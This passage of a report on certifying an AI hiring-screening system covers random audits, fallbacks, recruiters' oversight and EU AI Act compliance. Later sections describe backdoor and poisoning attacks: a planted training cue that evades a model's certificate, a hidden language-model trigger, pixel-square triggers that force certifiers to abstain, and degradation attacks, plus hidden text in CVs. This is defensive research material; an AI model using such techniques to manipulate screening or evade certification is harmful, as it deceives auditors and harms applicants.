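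Renewing the evidence is more dependable. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes a method for electricity grids that audits a random sample of cases from the current period and resets the threshold each time. The guarantee therefore does not depend on this week resembling last week, but it does require that cases be chosen for audit independently of their correct answers.

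For the screening system, recruiters would read a random sample of each week's automatic rejections. If they found no failures in a sample of 299, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate among that week's rejections was below 1 per cent. To claim the same confidence for all 52 weeks of a year together, it would need a failure-free sample of 692 every week.

| Method | What it guarantees | Assumption |
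|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score | Nothing by itself | Wrong answers get higher scores than right ones |
| Out-of-domain detector | A measured detection rate for named cases | Future strange inputs resemble those cases |
| Certified selective prediction | A limit on errors among answered cases, at a set confidence | New cases follow the same distribution as the labelled sample |
| Conformal risk control | A limit on the average loss | Exchangeable data; a bounded loss that never rises with λ |
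| Random audit in each period | A limit for that period, at a set confidence | The audit selects cases without regard to their right answers |

### What the system does next

Detection helps only if the system then responds sensibly. It can abstain, hand the case to a person, switch to a simpler system or stop in a safe state. If it abstains, someone or something else still has to decide. For example, if the screening software treated "no score" as zero, an abstention would become a rejection.

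A simpler system might be a set of rules that checks the application form for a required licence. This system has its own error rate, which the auditors must measure on the cases that reach it. Those cases are harder than average, so a good result on ordinary applications is weak evidence that the system will handle them well.

The fallback can also correct individual actions while the main system keeps running. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) studies "shields", which check each proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe, and tests them on simulated cars. A related design overrides a classifier just often enough to keep the difference between groups within a limit over a series of decisions.

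Much of the test depends on whether the system can stop safely. The screening system can, because holding applications overnight harms no one. The auditors then need to show that it holds them whenever it should, and that no rejection e-mails go out during the hold. The hold is safe only for a limited time, because if a vacancy closes on Friday, an application still waiting on Monday has in effect been rejected.

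An aircraft's flight controls have to keep working until the aircraft lands. Auditors of such a system test how well its backup performs, and for how long. The backup must also fail for different reasons than the main system. For example, if two screening models read text from the same broken PDF extractor, both will reject the same blank pages.

Fault injection, one of the tests in the AI Act mapping by Buscemi and colleagues, suits both kinds of system. Testers could make the extractor return blank text in a copy of the live system and record what happens to each application. They could also halve the number of recruiters to see whether the queue grows or the software starts rejecting applications to clear it.

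### How well people catch the model's errors

Most companies choose a person as the fallback, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The evidence on how well people do this job is mixed, and in hiring it is rather discouraging.

In the largest study of professionals, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, and just as often when the AI discriminated as when it was fair. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), a fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, so the advice affected the decisions more than human oversight did.

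People were even more compliant in a University of Washington experiment, picking the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90 per cent of the time. Without advice, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates, as *BiasLab* (2026) notes. The 528 participants completed 1,526 screening scenarios, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. They chose three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified, and the researchers simulated the AI's advice to control its bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

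Other results are better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured the gender fairness of recruiters' shortlists on a scale where higher is fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, recruiters choosing from those recommendations reached 0.791, and recruiters searching on their own reached 0.813. The recruiters removed much of the AI's bias, but shortlists were slightly fairer when recruiters worked without the AI.

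The way a tool presents its findings may explain part of the difference. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that points reviewers to the relevant passages in court files on unpaid debts. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and on one legal requirement they made 62 per cent fewer errors. A recruiter can check a finding such as "the licence is on page 2", but a score of 34 out of 100 gives them nothing to check.

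For the screening system, these findings change the result of deferral. The figure of 200 remaining errors assumes that recruiters correct all 300 errors in the deferred files. If they don't, and they add no new errors of their own, the totals are:

| Share of the 300 errors that recruiters correct | Errors left in 10,000 applications |
|---|---|
| 100% | 200 |
| 80% | 260 |
| 45% | 365 |
| 10% | 470 |

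The last two rows show what would happen if recruiters followed the model's wrong answers 55 or 90 per cent of the time, the rates at which participants followed the advice in the two experiments. Neither experiment tested files that a system had marked as doubtful. A warning might make people more careful, but the company can't assume the result in the top row.

A simulation of error checks in SNAP, the American food aid programme, suggests that detection and correction deserve equal attention. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) assumes that AI flags 80 per cent of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those, so 64 per cent are corrected overall. If only flagged cases are reviewed, 17 jurisdictions reach the target error rate when either figure falls to 60 per cent, and 21 do when either rises to 100 per cent. Adding ordinary review of unflagged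 cases raises the range to 24–27 jurisdictions, partly because some types of error never trigger a flag. All these detection and correction rates are assumptions, but the point about errors that never trigger a flag applies directly to confident rejections.

The auditors can measure the recruiters' performance by adding unmarked test applications to their queue. They choose applications on which several recruiters have already agreed, including some that the model gets wrong. They record how many of the model's wrong answers the recruiters correct and how many of its right answers they overturn, first with the model's score visible and then with it hidden. If the recruiters do better without the score, the company should hide it.

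The review queue also needs enough staff. Reviewing 1,000 deferred files a day at five minutes each takes 83 hours, the work of about eleven full-time recruiters. Auditors can't infer this workload from the model's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI agents whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. The auditors should therefore test the queue at its expected volume and at the higher volumes that an attacker might cause.

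### Testing recovery

Once the fault is repaired, the auditors check whether the system returns to normal and whether the company corrects what went wrong in the meantime. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists external impact as a separate problem, since restoring a system's internal state doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. The recruitment company can reload the previous day's model in minutes, but it can't recall rejection e-mails it has already sent.

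Suppose the text extractor breaks and an alarm goes off an hour later. At 10,000 applications a day, the model will have scored about 417 blank pages. The auditors check whether the company can identify those applicants, score them again and write to the ones it wrongly rejected. Waiting a day before e-mailing decisions would make this much easier, with almost no downside.

The system also needs a rule for when staff may switch the model back on. Without one, staff facing a growing queue may do so just because the alarm has stopped. A short test on fresh labelled applications, with a pass mark set in advance, would be enough.

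### A certificate with a prescribed action

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) proposes combining detection, response and recovery. It calls the conditions under which a model can be trusted the model's "competence envelope". Four kinds of stress can push a model outside this envelope: changes in the data, too little training data, contaminated data, and reduced computing resources.

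The envelope has two requirements. Conformal sets must contain the right answer at least 88 per cent of the time, against a nominal target of 90 per cent. The model's reasons must also stay stable, which the researchers measure by recording how much weight the model gives each input feature and calculating how far that profile has moved from a reference. The limit is 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no change.

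The certificate states whether current conditions are inside, on the edge of or outside the envelope, and prescribes whether to predict, abstain, defer or fall back. Outside the envelope, the system may step down from the full model to a smaller one, then to an interpretable one and finally to fixed rules. The operator finds out which stress caused the problem and recalibrates or retrains the model. The model resumes work only when it meets both requirements again.

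The case for examining a model's reasons rests on a theorem. Suppose two models are identical except that one ignores a certain input feature and the other gives it a large weight. If the feature is always zero in the test data, every test of their answers on those data will give the same result, but the models will behave differently once the feature appears in use. In the researchers' numerical check, accuracy was 82 per cent for one model and 41 per cent for the other. The theorem expresses the backdoor problem mathematically, and it applies only to tests on data where the feature is absent.

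The main experiment used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels reporting on war. A model trained on messages from January 2026 predicted which messages people would forward most. By May, its conformal sets contained the right answer 82 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent, and its share of confident errors had risen from 2 to 9 per cent. The envelope would have excluded the model from the later months. When the researchers cut the training data from 4,000 messages to 300, the model's answers still met their requirement, but its reasons, with a distance of 0.33, didn't. A second experiment, on 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate, gave similar results.

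Shakhovska and colleagues also built a monitor that needs no labels and used it to decide when to abstain:

| Share of inputs answered | Error rate, Telegram | Error rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 32% |
| 70% | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 19% | 23% |

On Telegram, the 30 per cent of inputs that the monitor set aside contained about 44 per cent of the errors, only moderately better than the 30 per cent expected from a random choice. To catch more than 60 per cent, it had to set aside about half the inputs. The task was much harder than the screening example, because a model that is wrong 29 per cent of the time makes too many errors for any small queue to hold. Even so, a company that claims to catch 60 per cent of its errors by deferring a tenth of its cases needs good evidence.

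The researchers write in their introduction that the monitor cuts error by 28 per cent, which matches the Reddit result when the model answers half the inputs. They also write that it predicts errors up to six years ahead, but the Reddit model learned from 2019 posts and the data end in 2023, four years later. The claim rests on a correlation of 0.90, calculated from at most five yearly figures.

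The evidence on manipulation is weaker than the theorem suggests. In one test, the researchers planted a rare cue in the Telegram training data, and the attack's success rate rose from 28 to 88 per cent. Accuracy on matching test data also rose, and the conformal sets showed no sign of the attack. The distance measured for the model's reasons rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed under the limit of 0.20, so the model would have kept its certificate. In a similar test on a language model, examining the model's reasons also did not reveal the hidden trigger, because the test inputs didn't contain it.

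Another experiment supports switching to a different input when one fails. The researchers combined two sources of information about each Reddit post and then corrupted the text. Weighting each source by the model's confidence gave an error rate of 45 per cent, no better than a plain average, because its confidence in the corrupted text stayed high. Weighting by how far each source had moved from its certified state gave 31 per cent. The screening system could similarly rely on the application form when a CV is garbled.

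For the recruitment company, the prescribed action and the rule for resuming work are the most useful parts of the proposal, and it could adopt both without the explanation test.

### Mistakes that auditors find

The audits that Schweighofer and colleagues describe often find that a company keeps no log of its fallback. Without a log, the company also can't see a fault in the detector, which would show up as a fall from 1,000 deferred files a day to 200.

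Another common mistake is to test an input filter only together with the model, which can hide a weakness in the filter. Suppose the language filter misses 40 per cent of foreign-language CVs, but the model happens to give those CVs middling scores, so they still reach a recruiter. The combined test finds no problem. After the next update, the model may confidently give the same CVs low scores, and the applicants will be rejected. Testing the filter separately would have shown the gap from the start.

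Auditors also see developers study only the cases that turned out as expected. Some find a systematic weakness in unusual cases and ignore it because the overall score is good. Others show users an explanation of the model's answer as a sign that the answer can be trusted. They should show an uncertainty estimate instead, because an explanation can look just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

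Test data for unusual conditions are often artificial. Schweighofer and colleagues describe developers who applied image filters to ordinary pictures instead of collecting pictures taken under those conditions. The recruitment company would make the same mistake if it blurred clean PDFs to imitate scans. Real scans have handwritten notes, missing pages and two columns that the software reads as one, and the fallback has to handle those.

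## Showing that the system meets the law and the standards

Most of the evidence for legal compliance comes from the tests for manipulation and failure. The AI Act adds four steps: the recruitment company classifies its system, makes it meet Articles 8 to 15, assesses it by one of the routes in Article 43, and compiles the documentation and declares that the system conforms. For a hiring system, the company takes all four steps itself, and no outside body has to approve the result.

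### Classifying the system

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but under Article 6(3) a provider can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human's assessment. The recruitment company can't use this exemption, because its software rejects people without any human assessment.

Adding a recruiter wouldn't qualify a CV-scoring system for the exemption, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still excludes every system that profiles people. EU privacy law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work, and scoring a CV fits that definition closely.

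The company also has to determine its legal role. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The recruitment company is both, because it built the model and runs it. An employer who logs in and sets the cut-off would probably be a deployer too.

If the company built its model on another firm's language model, Article 25(4) would require a written agreement with that firm specifying the information and technical access the company needs to meet its own duties. Without that access, the company might be unable to give its attack testers the weights.

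### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Their reasons included missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research gives the same new dates as the regulation.

| Date | What happens |
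|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for designating notified bodies began to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act began to apply, without the high-risk requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

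Private companies with older systems get a more generous exemption. If a system is in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The recruitment company could therefore launch its model in November 2027, leave the design alone and avoid these duties. The exemption would lose its value as the unchanged model became less suited to new CVs and job titles. Employers could also demand compliance in their contracts.

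### What Articles 8 to 15 require

Article 8 requires the system to meet the other articles in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art. The company can meet much of the rest with evidence it already has:

| Article | Main duty | Evidence for the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The ranked list of failures and the limits on wrongful rejections |
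| 10, data | Use representative data, and look for bias and correct it | Origin of the past hiring decisions; error rates for each group |
| 11, documentation | Prepare the technical file before launch and keep it up to date | The file itself |
| 12, logs | Record events automatically | Scores, deferrals and every use of the fallback |
| 13, information | Tell deployers how well the system performs and where it fails | Error rates, with the sampling rule and the attacks tested |
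| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Results of the unmarked test applications; a stop that holds all e-mails |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each throughout the system's life | Statistical tests, attack tests and fault injection |

Article 9 comes closest to the statistical approach to certification. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". They choose the thresholds themselves, but must do so before seeing the results. The remaining risk must also be "judged to be acceptable", and in a self-assessment the provider makes that judgement.

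Article 10 creates a practical problem for outside auditors. To find out whether the model wrongly rejects disabled applicants more often than others, someone has to know which applicants are disabled. Article 4a, added in 2026, permits the use of such sensitive data under six conditions, one of which is that no other party may receive or access the data. Auditors may therefore have to specify the calculation, let the company run it and check only the totals. Comparing men with women is easier, because EU privacy law doesn't class a person's sex as sensitive data.

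Article 14 requires the company to enable the people overseeing the system to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it doesn't require them to catch any particular share of errors. The company could train its recruiters, give them an override button and argue that it has met the duty, even if they follow the model's wrong answers about half the time, as professionals did with AI advice in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The unmarked test applications would show whether the oversight works.

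### Errors and attacks in Article 15

Article 15 separates failure behaviour from manipulation. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans, among other means, to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also control feedback loops. The screening model would create a feedback loop if the company retrained it only on applicants it had passed, because the training data would leave out the good applicants it had rejected.

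Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and attacks on confidentiality. An applicant who hides text in a CV could argue that this was not unauthorised, because anyone may send in a CV. The company should still defend against hidden text, because the list includes inputs of this kind.

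Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but neither sets a figure. One company could declare that its system wrongly rejects 1 per cent of suitable applicants and another could declare 10 per cent, and both would have met the duty to declare. To stop the second company, an authority would have to show that 10 per cent was inappropriate for recruitment. Benchmarks and measurement methods would make that easier, and the Commission must encourage their development.

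A company can easily omit its system's confident mistakes on ordinary CVs from the file. Paragraph 1 covers these mistakes under accuracy, and paragraph 4 covers how the system handles them. The company could describe its fallback for unreadable scans at length without mentioning that the fallback misses confident errors.

In non-binding guidance on the robustness duty, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends that systems detect inputs from outside their domain and be able to interrupt their own operation safely. One of its examples is a system that identifies false reports. Testers randomly change 5 per cent of the words in each report and check whether the system's answer stays stable. The recruitment company could run the same test on CVs as evidence for paragraph 4, but not for paragraph 5, because the changes are random.

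### Choosing the assessment route

Article 43 sets the procedure according to the type of system:

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Condition for self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider | None |
| Biometrics, such as remote identification | The provider or a notified body | The provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
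| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires | If the product law ties self-assessment to standards, these must also cover all the AI Act's requirements |
| AI in aircraft, cars and machinery | Whoever the sector's own law requires | Set by that law |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. The third row reflects a 2026 amendment, under which manufacturers don't need an outside assessor merely because their product contains high-risk AI.

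The recruitment company is in the first row, so it follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system in use match the documentation. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the result is a first-party declaration, not a certification.

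A notified body would check more thoroughly. Under Annex VII, it examines the quality management system and the documentation, can inspect the data, and can demand or run further tests. But the recruitment company can't choose this route. Each notified body's designation uses codes listed in the amended Act to specify which systems it may assess. According to the amending law, the codes for Annex III currently cover only biometrics. There is a code for AI that processes text, but a notified body can use it only together with a product or biometric code. The company can still buy a voluntary certificate, such as TÜV AUSTRIA's, and put the auditors' results in its file.

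The designation of notified bodies has started slowly. The rules for it have applied since August 2025, but in July 2026 legislators were still citing delays in national arrangements for conformity assessment. For now, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them, if an authority has checked that they meet certain requirements, including independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A manufacturer should ask such a body for evidence of its AI expertise, since it may not yet have been through the Act's full designation process.

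### Documentation and declaration

The technical file describes the system, its data, its design choices, its tests and its known limits. The person responsible must date and sign the test reports. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide.

The file should include failed tests. Suppose the model fails a test with a limit of 1 per cent and the company raises the limit to 2 per cent. The company may have a good reason, but it needs a fresh sample for the new test. The file should include both results, because a reader who saw only the second couldn't tell that the company had raised the limit.

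The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years and the logs for at least six months. On a hiring system, the CE marking means only that the provider has declared its own product compliant, though employers may mistake it for outside approval.

The company must also state in the declaration that a system which processes personal data complies with the GDPR, which could be the hardest statement to sign. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are made without human involvement, and the regulation's recitals give online recruitment as an example. European data protection authorities have accepted that an exceptionally large number of applications may justify automatic shortlisting. Even then, a rejected applicant must be able to obtain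 human review and contest the decision. The company therefore needs a staffed appeals process before it can sign, however well the model performs.

### Harmonised standards

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider doesn't have to work out for itself what "appropriate" means, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method must explain in its quality management system how that method ensures compliance.

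A standard gives this presumption only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, not as soon as it is published. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law before it is cited.

The standards are late. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was available.

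| Standard | Subject | Related article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Harmonised since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias; quality of datasets | 10 | Drafts |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft |

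The finished standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 until its publication), applies to every sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives July 2026 as its adoption date and October as the date it takes legal effect. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so the recruitment company can already obtain a presumption that its procedures meet Article 17, but not that its model meets Article 15.

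The cybersecurity draft covers the same attacks as Article 15(5). According to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it will provide "objective criteria" for judging technical solutions. If the final version includes pass marks, it could fill the largest gap in the Act. The public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body DIN (2026).

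The status of the accuracy and robustness draft is less clear. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists it as prEN 18229-2, and AESIA expects it to become the main standard for assessing both properties. But *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité dated July 2026, gives that number to a draft on transparency and includes no general draft on accuracy and robustness. The committee may have reorganised the series. A company should therefore check a standard's title and scope before relying on its number.

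To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry will then be addressed only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first version of a standard may therefore contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated disputes among the experts over working methods and participation, and attributes these disputes to the tension between speed and technical quality.

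### Credit from cybersecurity law

Two other EU laws can help a company meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. One is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software. Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, added in 2026, a high-risk system that falls under both laws counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration under that law covers the protection that Article 15 requires. General security measures such as encrypted storage wouldn't be enough if the declaration didn't cover protection against poisoned training data.

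The recruitment company may not be able to use this shortcut. The Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers products that a manufacturer places on the market, and a service that the company runs on its own servers will often fall outside it. If the company sold the screening software for employers to install, the Act would probably apply.

The second law is the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, under which the EU creates certification schemes. If a scheme is cited in the Official Journal, a system certified under it is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 that the certificate covers. The first scheme, EUCC, certifies products such as smart cards. An EUCC certificate for the hardware that stores the model's encryption keys could support a claim that outsiders can't steal the weights, but it wouldn't show whether hidden text in CVs can manipulate the model.

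Neither law helps with accuracy or honest errors.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, so it rests on different evidence from a test of the model. Auditors check whether managers have assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, set objectives, carried out internal reviews and corrected problems. They also sample records to see whether staff follow the procedures. A company without a harmonised standard for its model may be tempted to offer this certificate instead.

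Suppose the recruitment company's procedure requires a monthly review of wrongful rejections and lets managers accept the result if they record their reasons. The auditors could find that the company followed the procedure whether the review showed 100 or 500 wrongful rejections a day. They might question the managers' reasoning, but they would not test the model on a new sample of applications.

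A company with working procedures is still more likely to keep its logs, investigate complaints and notice when a model has changed. But ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act and gives no presumption of conformity. EN 18286 does give that presumption, but like ISO/IEC 42001 it is a standard for the organisation, so it can't replace a test of the model.

### Staged requirements in aviation

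Aviation regulators specify much more of the work between a requirement and a finished model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its learning assurance process in detail in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). In simplified form, the developer has to produce evidence at six stages:

1. Define the operating conditions and the requirements for the part of the system that learns.
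2. Collect and label the data, and show that they cover those conditions.
3. Choose the type of model, the training method and the performance measures before training.
4. Train the model and verify its performance and stability on separate data.
5. Convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and check that it still behaves as it did in training.
6. Verify the installed model against the original requirements and review the data and training independently.

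Each stage can reveal a fault that a final test would miss. If the recruitment company followed this process, stage 2 would show that its data contained few CVs from people with career breaks. Stage 5 would show whether compressing the model to save money had changed any decisions. The AI Act also requires the company to document its data and design choices, but the company decides how to divide the work and what counts as enough evidence at each point.

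EASA bases the required performance on what would happen if the function failed, so it doesn't set one accuracy figure for all models either. More critical functions need more evidence. The aviation authority also reviews that evidence, while the recruitment company approves its own.

The 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems to later guidance. The screening system's automatic rejections would count as more autonomous, since no human supervises each one. By this measure, the approach to autonomy is more cautious in aviation than in the AI Act's rules on hiring.

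Aviation is largely outside the AI Act's procedure. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and the 2026 law extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. EASA's existing approval system remains in place.

### The dispute over self-assessment

In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for third-party assessment of high-risk AI as a general rule, instead of self-assessment. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the legal requirements were so broad that the real rule-making would take place in private standards bodies.

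The objection to self-assessment is stronger when the provider also sets the threshold. A provider of hiring software decides what level of accuracy is "appropriate", measures it and judges the result. Biometric providers can avoid assessment by a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards in full, but hiring providers may assess themselves even though no standard for accuracy exists yet.

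Defenders reply that the law has to be flexible because it covers very different systems. A single error limit for exam scoring, recruitment and power grids would be too strict for some and too loose for others. They also point to a shortage of qualified assessors. The Act's recitals cite professional certifiers' limited experience in this area to justify self-assessment, at least for an initial period.

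Another argument against requiring an outside assessment is that it would add fees and delays, which would be hardest on small providers. Wery (2026) reports in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* that companies had complained about the expense of compliance, the missing standards and overlapping rules.

Finally, defenders rely on market surveillance, in which national authorities check systems already in use. An authority can demand the technical file and the logs, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the authority. Providers must report "serious incidents", which can include breaches of laws protecting those rights.

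This defence works well for failures that people notice, but wrongful rejections usually go unnoticed. The company can report discrimination only if it checks for discrimination, and an authority has little reason to examine the file until someone complains. A random inspection could find the problem, but that depends on how many inspectors the authority has and whether they can test a model.

Even with outside assessment, a notified body would have to decide what "appropriate" means, and different bodies might give different answers. Clear thresholds would help whoever does the assessment, so the missing standard on accuracy and robustness is the more urgent problem.

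How the standards are written is in dispute. The European Ombudsman investigated a complaint about the transparency of the process and the Commission's role in it. In its reply, the Commission stressed that it reviews each standard before citing it. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in a decision of 25 November 2026, according to the case record for the reply by the European Commission (2026). The decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not address whether standards bodies should decide questions such as how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

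The recruitment company can answer part of the criticism without waiting for a change in the law. It could publish its limits on wrongful rejections before testing, pay independent auditors to draw the sample, and publish the result whether the model passes or fails. Recruiters would need about 120 hours to read the general and career-break samples, a small expense for a company of this size.

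## How the three components depend on and constrain one another

If the recruitment company publishes a limit on wrongful rejections, it needs results from several different tests to show that it stays under that limit. Suppose it allows 1 per cent of its 8,000 daily rejections to be wrongful, or 80 a day. The number that remains is:

wrongful rejections left = W × (1 − d × r × c)

W is the number of wrongful rejections the model would make on its own, d is the share of these that it defers to recruiters, r is the share of deferred files that recruiters read, and c is the share of errors they correct in the files they read. With W = 100, d = 0.6, r = 1 and c = 0.45, 73 wrongful rejections remain and the company meets its limit. If recruiters have time to read only half the deferred files, about 87 remain and the company exceeds its limit.

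The legal component therefore comes first, because it should supply the number the technical tests have to meet. Article 15 of the AI Act gives no figure, so the company has to choose one and derive the limits for each test from it. If the auditors accepted any d and any c above 0.4, a system could pass both tests and still leave nearly 84 wrongful rejections a day.

### Inputs that the robustness evidence leaves out

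Failure behaviour has to cover everything that the robustness evidence does not. For the hidden-text test, that means scans, CVs in other languages, attacks outside the recipe, the small share of attacks that the limit allows, and stable wrong answers. *Position* argues that the only reliable information an operator gets from a certification method is the absence of a certificate.

A company can use such a method offline or online. Offline, it measures what share of a test set the method can certify and assumes that later inputs will be similar. Online, it checks every input as it arrives and has the model abstain when the check fails. This avoids the assumption about later inputs, but it can send a lot of work to the fallback. If the screening model did only as well as the smoothed language model did on news articles with three edited tokens, between about 3,100 and 4,000 applications a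 day would have no certificate.

### Attacks on the detector and the fallback

Because the system relies on a detector to decide which answers to trust, an attacker may target the detector instead of the answer. The attacker can make a wrong answer look safe, as Vo and colleagues did when they obtained large certified radii for altered images, or make right answers look doubtful, so that the system abstains and uses the fallback instead.

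In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) planted backdoors that make a system abstain. Their networks recognised handwritten digits or traffic signs, and a verifier checked each answer. The trigger was a 4 × 4 pixel white square in the corner of the image. In the poisoning version of the attack, the attacker adds randomly labelled training images that contain the square. The network can't learn a consistent answer for such images, so its scores for the different labels are too close for the verifier to complete a proof.

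When 1 per cent of extra training images were poisoned, the share of digit images with the trigger square that the verifier could certify fell from 88.3 to 15.6 per cent. In another test with the same settings, it fell to 3.5 per cent, and to 8.9 per cent with only 0.5 per cent poison. On images without the square, the certified share was 86.6 per cent, against 87.5 per cent without the attack, so an auditor who tested only clean images would have seen almost no change.

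According to the paper's abstract, 1 per cent poisoning can reduce the certified share by up to 95 percentage points. In the detailed results, a fall of that size occurs only with a stronger attacker who controls the whole training process, such as a supplier of finished models. That attacker's networks still labelled 98.6 per cent of triggered images correctly, but the certified share at the largest change tested fell from 94.8 per cent to zero. The published version, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023), reports that 1 per cent poisoning can make a system abstain on up to 100 per cent of triggered inputs.

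Existing defences against backdoors gave little protection. One removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data. After it removed three quarters of the neurons in one layer, the verifier could still certify only 38.0 per cent of triggered images, against 90.8 per cent of clean ones. Two programs that search for backdoors found nothing, because they are designed to detect triggers that push inputs towards one label.

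Because the network was trained to make proofs easier, the system would have returned certified wrong answers for triggered images instead of handing them over. At the largest change tested, the verifier still certified 93.6 per cent of triggered images despite the poisoning, but networks trained this way averaged only 8.8 per cent accuracy on such images, slightly worse than guessing among ten digits.

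An attacker can also cause abstentions without touching the training data. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that systems which check local robustness before answering are over-cautious by design. Suppose the pass mark is 50, an attacker can move a score by up to 2 points, and the system answers only if the score is at least 2 points from the mark. The attacker cannot push an application that scores 53 below 50, but can lower its score to 51, where the check fails and the system withholds an answer that would have been correct. Only applications that start at least 4 points from the mark are safe from this.

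Defenders of certified methods recommend that operators accept an answer only if its certified radius covers the largest possible attack. This check protects the answer but lets an attacker cause more abstentions.

### An overloaded review queue

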